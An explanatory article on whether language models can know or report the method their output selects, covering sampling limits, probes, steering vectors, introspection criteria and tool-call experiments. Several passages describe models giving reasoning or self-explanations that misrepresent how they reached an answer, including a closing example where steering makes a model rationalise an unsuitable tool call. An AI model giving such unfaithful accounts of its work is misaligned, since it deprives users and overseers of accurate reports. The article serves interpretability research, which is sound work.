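# Whether a language model can know which method its own output has selected

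## What it would mean for a model to know its own method

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Many of the problems that people bring to these assistants allow more than one method. To multiply two numbers, an assistant can work through the steps on the page, use a calculator program or simply state the answer. It often announces its choice with a sentence such as "I will use long multiplication," which then becomes part of the text that the model continues. Whether the model knows what it has chosen is hard to settle because "know" can mean several things, and a model could know its method in one sense but not in another.

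### How a model comes to read its own words

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. Layer by layer, the pass computes a hidden state at each token position: a long list of numbers that holds whatever the network has worked out at that point. The final hidden state at the last position, *h*, then yields a probability for every token that could come next. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

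p(next token | text so far) = softmax(*W h*)

*W* is a grid of learned weights that turns the hidden state into one score per token, and softmax rescales those scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

*Heads or Tails* (2025) describes how a separate sampling function uses the probabilities and, in most set-ups, a random number to choose one token. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) explains that this token is then added to the text and that generating the next one requires another complete pass through the network. If the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that opens a calculator call and 0.4 to the digit 4, the random draw determines the method, which limits what anything inside the network could know beforehand.

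Once the model has produced "I will use long division", every later pass takes those words as input, just as it takes the user's question. In ordinary writing, long division tends to follow such a sentence, so the sentence makes long division more likely. The model may still use another method, and nothing in the basic procedure checks the continuation against the announcement. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) makes the same two points about written reasoning in general: later passes condition on it, and later computation may still ignore it.

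### One product, three ways

Take 47 × 86 = 4042.

A model can multiply 47 by 86 by writing out the partial products, 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3760, and then adding them, 282 + 3760 = 4042. Text like this, which a model writes before its answer or action, is called a chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes such steps as an external memory. The network doesn't have to keep 282 in its internal state while it works out 3760, because 282 is already in the text when it adds the two.

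The model can also write a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a calculator and supplies 47 and 86. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model runs nothing itself. Outside software reads the request, does the multiplication and puts 4042 into the conversation, where the next forward pass takes it as input. The model receives a description of the tool and the inputs it accepts, but never the tool's code.

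The model can also answer "4042" straight away. That takes one forward pass per token in the number, and the text contains no procedure.

The named method is the procedure that the model's own words announce or begin. One version names partial products, another names a call to a calculator, and the immediate answer names no method. The internal computation is what the network does between reading its input and scoring the next token, whether or not any text describes it. All three versions require some internal computation, but of very different kinds. With the calculator, the network has to put two numbers into the right slots and later copy out the result, and it need not multiply anything. For the immediate answer, it has to get from 47 and 86 to 4042 by some internal route. The written version combines a stated procedure with immediate answers to smaller questions, such as "47 × 6 = 282".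 The partial products show how the small results fit together but not how the network arrived at 282.

Suppose someone asks the model how it got 4042, and it replies that it worked out two partial products and added them. Anyone can check that reply against the page if the model wrote out its working. The same reply is a much bolder claim if the model answered immediately, because with no partial products on the page, it has to be about the network's internal computation. Checking it then requires tools for examining that computation.

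Even the steps a model writes out may play no part in producing its answer. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning text that takes part in the computation from text that rationalises an answer the network had already reached. A model could in principle have reached 4042 before it wrote 282. The partial products would then be correct but would misrepresent how the model got its answer.

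### Five questions

"Does the model know its method?" breaks up into questions that need different evidence.

1. Is the choice present in the hidden state before the model writes it? Just before the first token of its response to 47 × 86, the network may already be in a different state on the runs that will go to the calculator. Or there may be no difference to find until a token settles the matter.
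2. Do the written words govern what follows? A model that announces partial products may or may not write them, and its final answer may or may not depend on them.
3. Does the choice reflect the model's real abilities? A model that always gets 47 × 86 right unaided has no need of a calculator for it. Tool need means that a given model fails a given task without the tool, and the way to measure it is to take the tool away and make the model try.
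4. Can the model report how it got its answer? For the written version and the calculator call, a true report could come straight off the page. For the immediate answer it could not.
5. Can the model predict its choice better than an outsider can? Asked whether it would use a calculator for 47 × 86, the model makes a self-prediction, a forecast of its own output in a described case. An outsider who has seen how the model handled other sums can make the same forecast.

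A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the rest. A calculator call might be clearly predictable from the hidden state even on a sum that the model never gets wrong. A model might forecast its calculator calls perfectly and still be unable to describe accurately how it produces "4042" without a calculator. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* distinguishes descriptions of a model's behaviour (what it outputs, and in which circumstances) from descriptions of its mechanism (the features and circuits inside it). A forecast of a tool call describes behaviour, while an account of how the model produces an immediate answer describes mechanism. A model could have learned a lot about its behaviour without any means of inspecting its mechanism.

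### The basic research tools

Researchers usually test whether a choice is present in the hidden state by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from the state's list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, such as the probability that a calculator call is coming. Researchers usually measure its success by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two runs that ended in a tool call, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that did not, it ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

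A high probe score shows that the network contains the information, but *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) notes that the model may not use it. For example, the network might encode that a sum has large numbers in it, and a probe could predict the tool call from that, even if the model's choice depends on something else.

Steering comes closer to showing cause and effect. Researchers add a chosen direction to the model's hidden state during a run and see whether its behaviour changes. A common way to find a direction is to average the hidden states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Li, Damianou and colleagues do this with safe and unsafe requests. For 47 × 86, researchers would contrast runs that lead to the calculator with runs that lead to a direct answer. If adding the resulting direction makes calculator calls more frequent and subtracting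 it makes them rarer, the direction has some influence on the choice.

Other tests need no access to the inside of the network. A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it to developers as a way to skip preambles or enforce an output format. An experimenter can use a prefill to write out a method as if the model had chosen it, or to plant an error. For example, a model asked for 47 × 86 could be given the prefill "47 × 6 = 282, 47 × 80 = 3770" and left to finish. An answer of 4052 means that it added the two written products. An answer of 4042 is more ambiguous, because the network may have computed the product another way or corrected the faulty line.

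For written reasoning, *Understanding LLM Failures* proposes a fuller set of comparisons. It compares a direct answer with answers given after the model's own reasoning, a correct chain of thought supplied by the experimenter, a minimally corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of the same length. The irrelevant text controls for the extra passes in which the network can compute when it has more tokens, whatever their content.

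### Privileged access

One problem with self-report and self-prediction is that a model can be right about itself without having any access to itself that others lack. Philosophers illustrate this kind of access with hunger, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applies the example to language models. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your face, your words or a measurement.

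A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outsider with the same text and behavioural record cannot use. Reading its own transcript does not meet that standard. If the model has written out 282 and 3760 and then reports that it used partial products, the report is correct, but a different model could have given the same report after reading the same text.

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a less demanding, "lightweight" conception, on which a self-report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In their main case, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges whether its temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of sampling, was high or low. The temperature affects the sentence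 and the sentence affects the judgment, so the causal link runs through text that anyone can read.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping subject's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. The subject correctly concludes that he has a fever, but he has learned it exactly as a bystander would. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) excludes such cases with a criterion of "internality", which requires that the internal state's influence on the description not pass through the model's earlier outputs. The objection to counting rereading as introspection seems right if the question is whether a model can do better than an outsider. Rereading is still useful, because a model that reads its own columns and continues in columns knows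 its named method as any reader would, and for many tasks that is enough.

Researchers agree less on what information and resources the outsider should have. Aoki and colleagues give the outsider only the model's input and output texts. Song and colleagues ask whether the model's process is more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. Belinda Li compares the model with a second model that has equivalent resources for training and use, and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Giving the outsider more matters a good deal for choices of method, because an outsider who has seen a model use a calculator for a thousand two-digit products can predict what it will do with the next one without any inside information.

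### Second-order computation

A model's report can depend on its internal state without coming from any mechanism that monitors that state. Lindsey imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is true, but nothing in the network had registered the thought before the word appeared. A model could produce "I will use the calculator" in the same way, with a leaning towards the calculator completing a stock phrase that then commits the model to using it.

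That case lacks second-order computation, a process that monitors another process rather than recalling a stored fact about oneself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, treat it as a requirement in addition to privileged access. Taking a hidden state as input is not enough, since every layer of the network does that. They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

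A report based on a stored fact is the easier kind to distinguish from one based on monitoring. A model may have learned in training that it uses a calculator for large products. This may usually be true, but the model would give the same report even when it did the multiplication unaided, whereas a monitor's report would change with the method used.

Self-simulation is harder to classify. A model asked how it would handle 47 × 86 might silently start on the problem and read off what it was about to write. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, because an observer could not recover the simulated response from the prompt. But they deny that it is second-order, since the model has only done the task and looked at the result. Belinda Li's definition is stricter and excludes a model that runs itself and then observes the output, because a second model could run the same simulation.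 Whether it also excludes a silent run inside the network depends on how hard it would be for the second model to match that run.

There is no accepted test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Singh and colleagues list signs that would strengthen the case. If a researcher claims that some feature in the hidden state represents "I am guessing", the feature should respond to guesses about capital cities as well as guesses on multiplication problems. The network should use the feature to hedge or check the answer. The feature should also track guessing rather than whatever usually triggers it. For example, if large numbers usually trigger it, it should stay inactive on a large multiplication problem that the model has mastered and activate on a small one where the model is guessing.

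## What the architecture permits

A model can report or predict its choice of method only if information about the choice reaches the part of the network that produces the report. Nearly all current language models are transformers. The transformer design determines the routes this information can take and limits how much anyone could know about a choice before the model has written it.

### From the prompt to the next token

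Each layer updates the hidden state at every token position by adding two contributions to it, in the form that *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives:

new state = old state + attention + MLP

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that each attention head weighs the current position and all earlier ones, gathers information from them and adds it to the state at the current position. *Sightline* (2026) points out that only attention moves information between positions in a standard transformer. In some variants, some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions.

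*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The layers also run in a fixed order. Suppose layer 30 of a 40-layer network determines that 47 × 86 is too hard to do unaided. Layer 5 at that position has already run, so it can't use the result. Layer 5 at the next position can't use it either, because attention in layer 5 reads only what the earlier positions held at that depth. Layers 31 to 40 can use it, both at the same position and at every later one that attention reaches. The result can reach the early layers only by affecting a token, since each new token enters the network at the first layer.

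A choice of method can therefore persist in two ways. Later tokens can attend to earlier hidden states, but only in layers above the one that produced them. The choice can also persist in a written token, which carries much less information but is available to every layer.

A word such as "calculator" also leaves a trace in the hidden states that follow it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a smooth function of the network's weights, of a kind that is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly small set of them. One setting of the weights that gives the two texts different states is enough to rule out the first case. The paper also shows that ordinary training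 doesn't move the weights into that small set, and it reports billions of comparisons on six models in which no two texts had the same state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result to the model's output probabilities.

The theorem has less practical force than it might seem, because even a difference that no later layer responds to would satisfy it. It also assumes exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't cover networks whose numbers are rounded to save memory.

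### The guessing game

Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a language model told to pick a secret number, unlike a person, may not have picked one by the time it is asked what the number is. In his example, a user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7.

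Now suppose the model runs without randomness until that question and samples at random only for its answer. Repeated runs may give 7, 3 and 1. Every run had the same text up to the question and therefore the same hidden states, so the difference must have come from the random draw. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to mean the mistake of treating the later answer as evidence of an earlier choice. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) made a similar point about the game of twenty questions, in which the model generates the "secret" object when it reveals it.

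Shkolnikov tried a version of the game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with ten numbered options. When he told the models to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across the options. When he specified option 8 as the secret choice in the instructions, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability. When he let sampling pick an option and then placed that option in the conversation, the models later favored it in about 99% of cases.

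No run could have its own secret choice, because Shkolnikov's program wrote "DONE" itself, so all runs had the same transcript and therefore the same state. No experiment was needed to show this. The experiment did show that the answers were not all the same, and that the models relied almost completely on a choice once it was in the text.

The argument seems right, but it only rules out a choice that varies between runs. The model could still have chosen a number, because the prompt could lead the network to the same one every time. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had one number in mind and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" across the ten questions should add up to 1. For eleven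 of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they said "no" to nearly everything.

One version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, looked more like a player with a number in mind, but Huang and colleagues' explanation, that the model judges how plausible each guess is, still seems better. At a temperature of 1, its rates added up to 1.085. It said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials at a temperature of 1 and in 89.5% at 0.1. These results alone would fit a model that settles on 7 nearly every time. However, the total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, which is hard to explain if the model had a number in mind.

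Another of their tests is weaker evidence. They had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, and it avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of trials. When they told it the object at every step, the figure rose to only 21%. Much of the failure must therefore come from something other than the lack of a hidden object.

Shkolnikov's argument also depends on the text being the same in every run. If a model wrote its own acknowledgement, it could write "Done!" in one run and "All set" in another. These would lead to different hidden states, which might make different numbers more likely. Many models write private reasoning before they reply, and a model that writes "I'll take 4" there has chosen a number, even though the user can't see it.

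In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning between turns. They prove that an agent restricted to the public conversation can't both leave more than one secret possible and answer consistently with whichever one is the actual secret. Suppose the public record of a Hangman game fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The correct reply depends on the word, but the agent has the same input in both cases. Random sampling doesn't help, because the probability of each reply is the same whichever word is the secret. When Baldelli and colleagues gave agents a private memory that lasted across turns, their answers became consistent again.

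The proof has the same gap as the number-guessing argument, because it assumes the secret could be either word. An agent that worked out "cat" again from the same opening each time would be consistent without memory.

The moment before a model writes "I will use the calculator" corresponds to the moment before the user asks for the number. The network may already give the calculator a high probability. But if sampling could still have selected another method, a later claim that "I had already decided on the calculator" describes a decision that hadn't been made at that point.

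### The ceiling on forecasts

Suppose that the state before sampling gives column multiplication a probability of 0.6 and the calculator 0.4. Someone who reads that state and forecasts column multiplication will be right 60% of the time. Mixing the forecasts makes things worse. If the forecaster says "column" with probability *q*, the chance of being right is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

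which is at most 0.6, when *q* = 1. The limit applies equally to a linear probe, to a researcher with every weight of the network and to the model itself. The only way past it is to know the random number that the sampler will use. *Heads or Tails* treats the output as a deterministic function of the input once that number is fixed, but no hidden state before the draw contains it.

Over many prompts, the best possible accuracy is the average of the largest method probability:

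ceiling = average over prompts *x* of max over methods *m* of P(*m* | *x*)

If three prompts have largest probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the ceiling on a probe's accuracy is their average, 0.75. A probe that is right 75% of the time on such prompts is as accurate as it can be. If a probe forecasts tool calls correctly 95% of the time on a large set of new prompts, the model's largest probabilities on those prompts must have averaged at least 0.95.

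A single written token can be enough to identify the method a model's output has selected. Once the model has written "column" in "I will use column multiplication", anyone who reads the text knows which method it named.

Often the choice is settled more gradually, because the first token doesn't name a method. Suppose the response starts with "I" with probability 0.4 and with "Let" or "First" with probability 0.3 each. After "I", the model uses the calculator 85% of the time, and after either of the others it uses column multiplication 90% of the time. Column multiplication still has an overall probability of 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.6, but a forecaster who has seen the first token can be right in 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 88% of cases. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on where in the response the researcher takes the hidden state. A reading taken one token into the answer may look like foresight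 even though sampling that token has already largely determined the method.

Greedy decoding removes the limit because the model always takes the token with the highest score. The prompt then fixes the entire response, so a forecast can in principle be right every time. The forecaster still has to apply the rule token by token. In the example, greedy decoding starts with "I", the most probable single token. If the highest-scoring tokens after it lead to the calculator, the model uses the calculator on every run, even though sampling would have produced column multiplication 60% of the time. The rule only applies a fixed procedure to the scores, as Shkolnikov notes, and does not add a decision inside the network.

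Most practical settings fall in between. Where one token decides between two methods, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises 0.6 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. Some samplers also discard unlikely tokens. In a separate experiment with yes/no questions about an equipment log, Shkolnikov found that the sampler could produce the false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. A researcher therefore has to calculate a particular model's ceiling from the probabilities that remain after these adjustments.

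### Selecting a procedure inside the network

The sampling limit applies to methods that the model names or begins in text. A network can also select a procedure within one forward pass, before any sampling, and the input then fully determines the selection. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen et al., 2023) proves that a single transformer can select a procedure this way.

Bai and colleagues' networks receive a list of examples, each with some input numbers and a label, then a new input whose label they must predict. The input doesn't specify a procedure. The network must infer the pattern during the forward pass, without changing its weights, and the best way to do this depends on the data. One candidate procedure, ridge regression, predicts the label as a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. Noisier labels call for a larger penalty. In this setting the ideal penalty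 is *d*σ²/*N*, where *d* is the number of inputs per example, *N* the number of examples and σ the noise level. With *d* and *N* both 20, the ideal penalty is 0.01 for a noise level of 0.1 and 0.25 for a noise level of 0.5.

Bai and colleagues construct two ways for a network to select a procedure. In one, called "post-ICL validation" (ICL stands for in-context learning), the network fits several candidate procedures to some of the examples and measures each one's error on the rest. It then outputs a blend of the predictions from the candidates whose error is close to the lowest. Once the candidates' predictions are in the hidden state, three layers are enough to compare the errors and blend the predictions.

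In "pre-ICL testing", the network first checks the data to choose between predicting a category and predicting a quantity. It gives each label a score of 1 if the label is exactly 0 or 1, and a score of 0 if it is clearly neither, then averages the scores. A single attention layer with six heads can compute this average. If all the labels are 0 or 1, the network's output approximates logistic regression, a standard method for two categories. If the labels vary continuously, it approximates least squares, a standard method for fitting quantities.

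These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they use a simplified form of attention and don't show that training finds the same mechanism. Bai and colleagues therefore also trained networks, including one with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on a mixture of two noise levels. The GPT-2 network came close to the best ridge regression at both levels, while networks trained on one level did worse on the other. A single fixed penalty couldn't have done as well, so some form of selection is likely.

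*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) extends the behavioural result, finding that models select a method even when the examples come from types of function absent from training. The mechanism is less clear. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) constructs a three-layer network that selects which earlier token to copy, and the network's attention patterns resemble those of trained transformers. But *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still calls it an open question how a transformer selects the correct rule.

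The ability to select a procedure doesn't give the network a way to name it. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the network outputs a predicted label, and training rewards only the label's accuracy. In the validation construction, the blended prediction replaces the candidates' separate predictions in the hidden state, and no entry records which candidate did best. If several did almost equally well, the output may mix them, and then no single name would be correct. A language model could likewise recall 6 × 7 from memory and work out 47 × 86 by another internal method, while printing only the answer in both cases.

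Pre-ICL testing comes closer to supporting a report, because the average label score is an explicit number that distinguishes the two kinds of task. But a network would need further weights to turn that number into the word "classification", and training on label predictions alone does not reward developing them. Those weights would also have to be in layers after the one that computes the score, since earlier layers could receive the result only through a written token.

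## Experiments that read and change the choice of a tool

Tool calls are convenient for studying choices of method because the output shows whether the model called a tool. Researchers can record the hidden state before the model writes anything, then label the recording with what the model went on to do. A transformer can favour a tool at that early point, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. A probe that predicts the call may also be detecting something other than a choice.

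### Reading the choice before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a probe could read a model's decision to call a tool before the model wrote the first word of its reasoning. They studied two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, that write out a chain of thought before they act.

One of their two benchmarks was *When2Call*. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built it from questions that need a tool, such as requests for live information or database records, and had a language model write altered versions of them. Some altered questions leave out a detail that the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. Others ask for something related that the tool can't supply, such as a student's grades when the model can only look up student records, so the model should say that it can't answer. The test set has 1,295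 questions that call for the tool, 1,062 with a missing detail and 1,295 that the model can't answer with the tools it has, and a direct answer is incorrect for all of them.

Esakkiraja and colleagues report different proportions for the same benchmark, and say a direct answer is correct for about 12% of items. The discrepancy doesn't affect their probes, because they trained the probes on what the model did, not on what it should have done. Their second benchmark, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that suit the available tool with requests for which no available tool is relevant.

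They trained a separate linear probe for each sampled layer at each of nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it. Before the reasoning began, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Since no probe can predict the sampler's random draws, scores this high also suggest that the two options were about equally likely on few items.

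The scores then dropped, reaching their lowest point about 5% of the way into the reasoning, and climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end on more than 80% of items. Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. It may also occur because the hidden state early in the reasoning has to help predict the next word of a sentence about what the user wants. The state from before the reasoning is still available through attention, so a lower score at one position doesn't show that the choice has become undecided again.

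An accurate early forecast also doesn't show that the model decided before it reasoned. If a request plainly matches the available tool, the reasoning might entirely determine the choice, and a probe could still have predicted it from the prompt. Similarly, a student's answer to an easy exam question is predictable even if the student works it out from scratch.

Early forecasts work for many behaviours besides tool calls. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B explain its reasoning before answering questions from 27 text-classification datasets. Their probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and forecast the answer. They accepted a forecast only when the probe's confidence exceeded a threshold above which it had been right at least 90% of the time on separate data. Otherwise, they let the model write its explanation. This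 cut computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

Similar probes forecast whether the model would decline to answer. They made confident forecasts for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, but for only 15% of one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. They were less accurate when the model wrote longer outputs, and they could not predict whether an answer would be wrong. Despite the paper's title, the forecasts come from a classifier that Ashok and May trained on a record of the model's behaviour, not from the model itself.

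*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also trains probes for whether a model needs the tool, and likewise finds that the model's upcoming action is easy to read across most layers and token positions.

### What the request alone gives away

A request for today's weather usually leads to a call to a weather tool, so a classifier can predict the call just by recognising the topic. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how much of their result in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* this could explain.

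The researchers tested whether a model's hidden state shows which of several tools a request needs. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of two or three example prompts to get a "tool vector". For a new request, they chose the tool whose vector was closest in direction to the request's hidden state. On BFCL, this method picked the correct tool for 53–74% of requests with three instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions).

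Wu and colleagues then gave the requests to a text encoder, a small separate model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The encoder received neither the list of tools nor anything from inside the language models. The same method of comparison with labelled examples, applied to the encoder's numbers, identified the correct tool for 81% of requests.

An outsider with only the request therefore did about as well as a reader of the hidden state. The problem is even clearer in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The base version of Gemma 3 4B wrote the correct tool name for only 3% of requests, but the method identified the correct tool from its hidden state for 75%, so it usually wasn't reading the call that the model was about to make. The instruction-tuned version had the opposite gap, with 92% of its calls correct and a reading accuracy of 74%.

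These results don't refute Esakkiraja and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues scored their readings against the correct tool, while the earlier probes predicted what the model did. But Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier that sees only the prompt. On When2Call, such a classifier could presumably learn to detect a missing detail or an unsuitable tool. Without that comparison, an AUROC of 0.95 could reflect either a decision or the features of the prompt that usually lead to one.

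Wu and colleagues have some evidence that a probe can pick up more than the topic of a conversation. In airline customer-service conversations, where every tool concerns the same subject, a probe still predicted the model's next tool call better than it did with shuffled labels or noise. Those controls rule out chance, but an outsider who read the whole conversation might have predicted the calls too.

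In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found early choices without looking at hidden states. They let a model reason in full, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence. At every cut, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, so the model had to answer at once. These forced answers show when the model's eventual answer first appears and whether they change along the way.

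When the task was to pick one tool from a fixed set, the forced choice stayed the same at every point from no reasoning to the complete chain of thought in 87–99% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. For mathematics problems with numerical answers, the forced answer stayed the same throughout in only 8–31% of cases. Across all four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last change.

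The contrast between tools and numbers suggests that the request often makes the right tool obvious, whereas a numerical answer has to be worked out. For 47 × 86, a model could choose the calculator at once but need several written steps to reach 4042 without it. The 760 later tokens weren't necessarily wasted. Some may have checked the answer, and only someone who has seen the whole sequence can tell which change was the last.

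Probes can also look better on artificial tests than on real tools. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for probes that predict mistaken tool choices on a synthetic benchmark, but their advantage over a simpler attention-based measure shrinks with real tool descriptions. Wu and colleagues predicted wrong calls on BFCL from how closely a request's hidden state matched two tool vectors at once, with AUROCs of only 0.61–0.78. They had between 13 and 61 errors per model to learn from.

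Information that a probe can read perfectly may still have no influence on the tool call. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) describes a probe that can read from Qwen3-32B which tool calls depend on which others. When the researchers replaced the relevant hidden states, the change carried through to the probe's later readings, but the model still made the same tool call. Probing alone therefore shows only that information about a call is present early.

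### Changing whether the model calls a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues took the hidden states from just before the reasoning and averaged them separately over runs that ended in a tool call (μ₊) and runs that didn't (μ₋). The difference is their steering vector:

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

In a new run, they replaced the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards a tool call and a negative one pushes away from it. For each direction, they used 100 cases in which the unsteered model had done the opposite, so every flip is a change of decision.

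| Model and benchmark | Strengths (α) | Tool calls removed (%) | Tool calls added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10 / 26 / 49 | 16 / 38 / 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 6 / 12 / 26 | 11 / 32 / 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10 / 9 / 11 | 3 / 13 / 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10 / 20 / 30 | 9 / 27 / 58 | 29 / 52 / 79 |

As a control, they steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task whose hidden states were of similar size. This flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark. The effect of steering with the tool-call direction therefore depends on something about that direction, not only on the size of the disturbance.

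The larger figures make the evidence for an early decision look stronger than it is. With α = 1, the formula moves the average no-tool state onto the average tool state. If the formula is applied as written, α = 12 moves it twelve times as far, and at α = 4 no more than 16% of decisions flipped in any setting. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so a flip shows only that the direction can affect the decision at some stage, which might be during the reasoning or at the moment of the call.

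Qwen3-4B was harder to steer when it acted without reasoning first. At the highest steering strength, 18–29% of its decisions flipped, compared with 26–62% when it reasoned. Steering may work partly through the text of the chain of thought, although a longer response also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B. They turned off the model's reasoning, so the first token of its response is either a marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply. They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb. The model calls the tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only the pairs in which the verb made this difference.

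They averaged the difference between the two hidden states over 300 pairs, at layer 24 and the last position of the prompt. Adding that difference once, without rescaling it, produced a tool call on all 200 "discuss"-type prompts set aside for testing. Subtracting it removed the call from all 200 "write"-type prompts. The same direction, rescaled for each task, also controlled calls for web searches, database queries and emails. Random vectors of equal length had no effect on those calls.

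The vector controlled tool calls less completely in long telecom-support conversations from the τ²-Bench benchmark, where the model had between 16 and 43 tools. Subtracting the vector removed 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors removed 1.5% of calls and added none. These results were weaker than the perfect scores on coding prompts, probably in part because the coding prompts were selected as pairs in which a single verb could flip the model's decision.

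The model computes the first token's probabilities from the position that Gong and colleagues edited, so some difference had to exist there. Their more informative finding is that a single direction largely controls the outcome across different tools and wordings. They also copied hidden states from "write"-type prompts into the matching "discuss"-type prompts, one position and layer at a time. In the earlier layers, the tool call returned only when they copied the state at the verb. By layer 24, copying the state at the end of the prompt restored the call every time. On these prompts, a probe at the verb's position could predict the call just by recognising the word.

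They also found that calling the tool was close to the default. With neutral wording, the average probability of a call was 0.85, mostly because the prompt included a template for writing one. Verbs such as "discuss" lowered the probability to 0.004, while verbs such as "write" had little effect. If a model explained its call by saying "you asked me to write code", the explanation would sound right but leave out most of the mechanism.

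### Reasons for an imposed decision

In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Unsteered, Qwen3-4B reasons that it has no way to play music and tells the user so. The probe had given a tool call a probability of 0.16. With steering at α = 12, the model's reasoning again mentions the mismatch between the tool and the request, but then treats the volume tool as if it could play the song. It concludes, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100," and makes the call.

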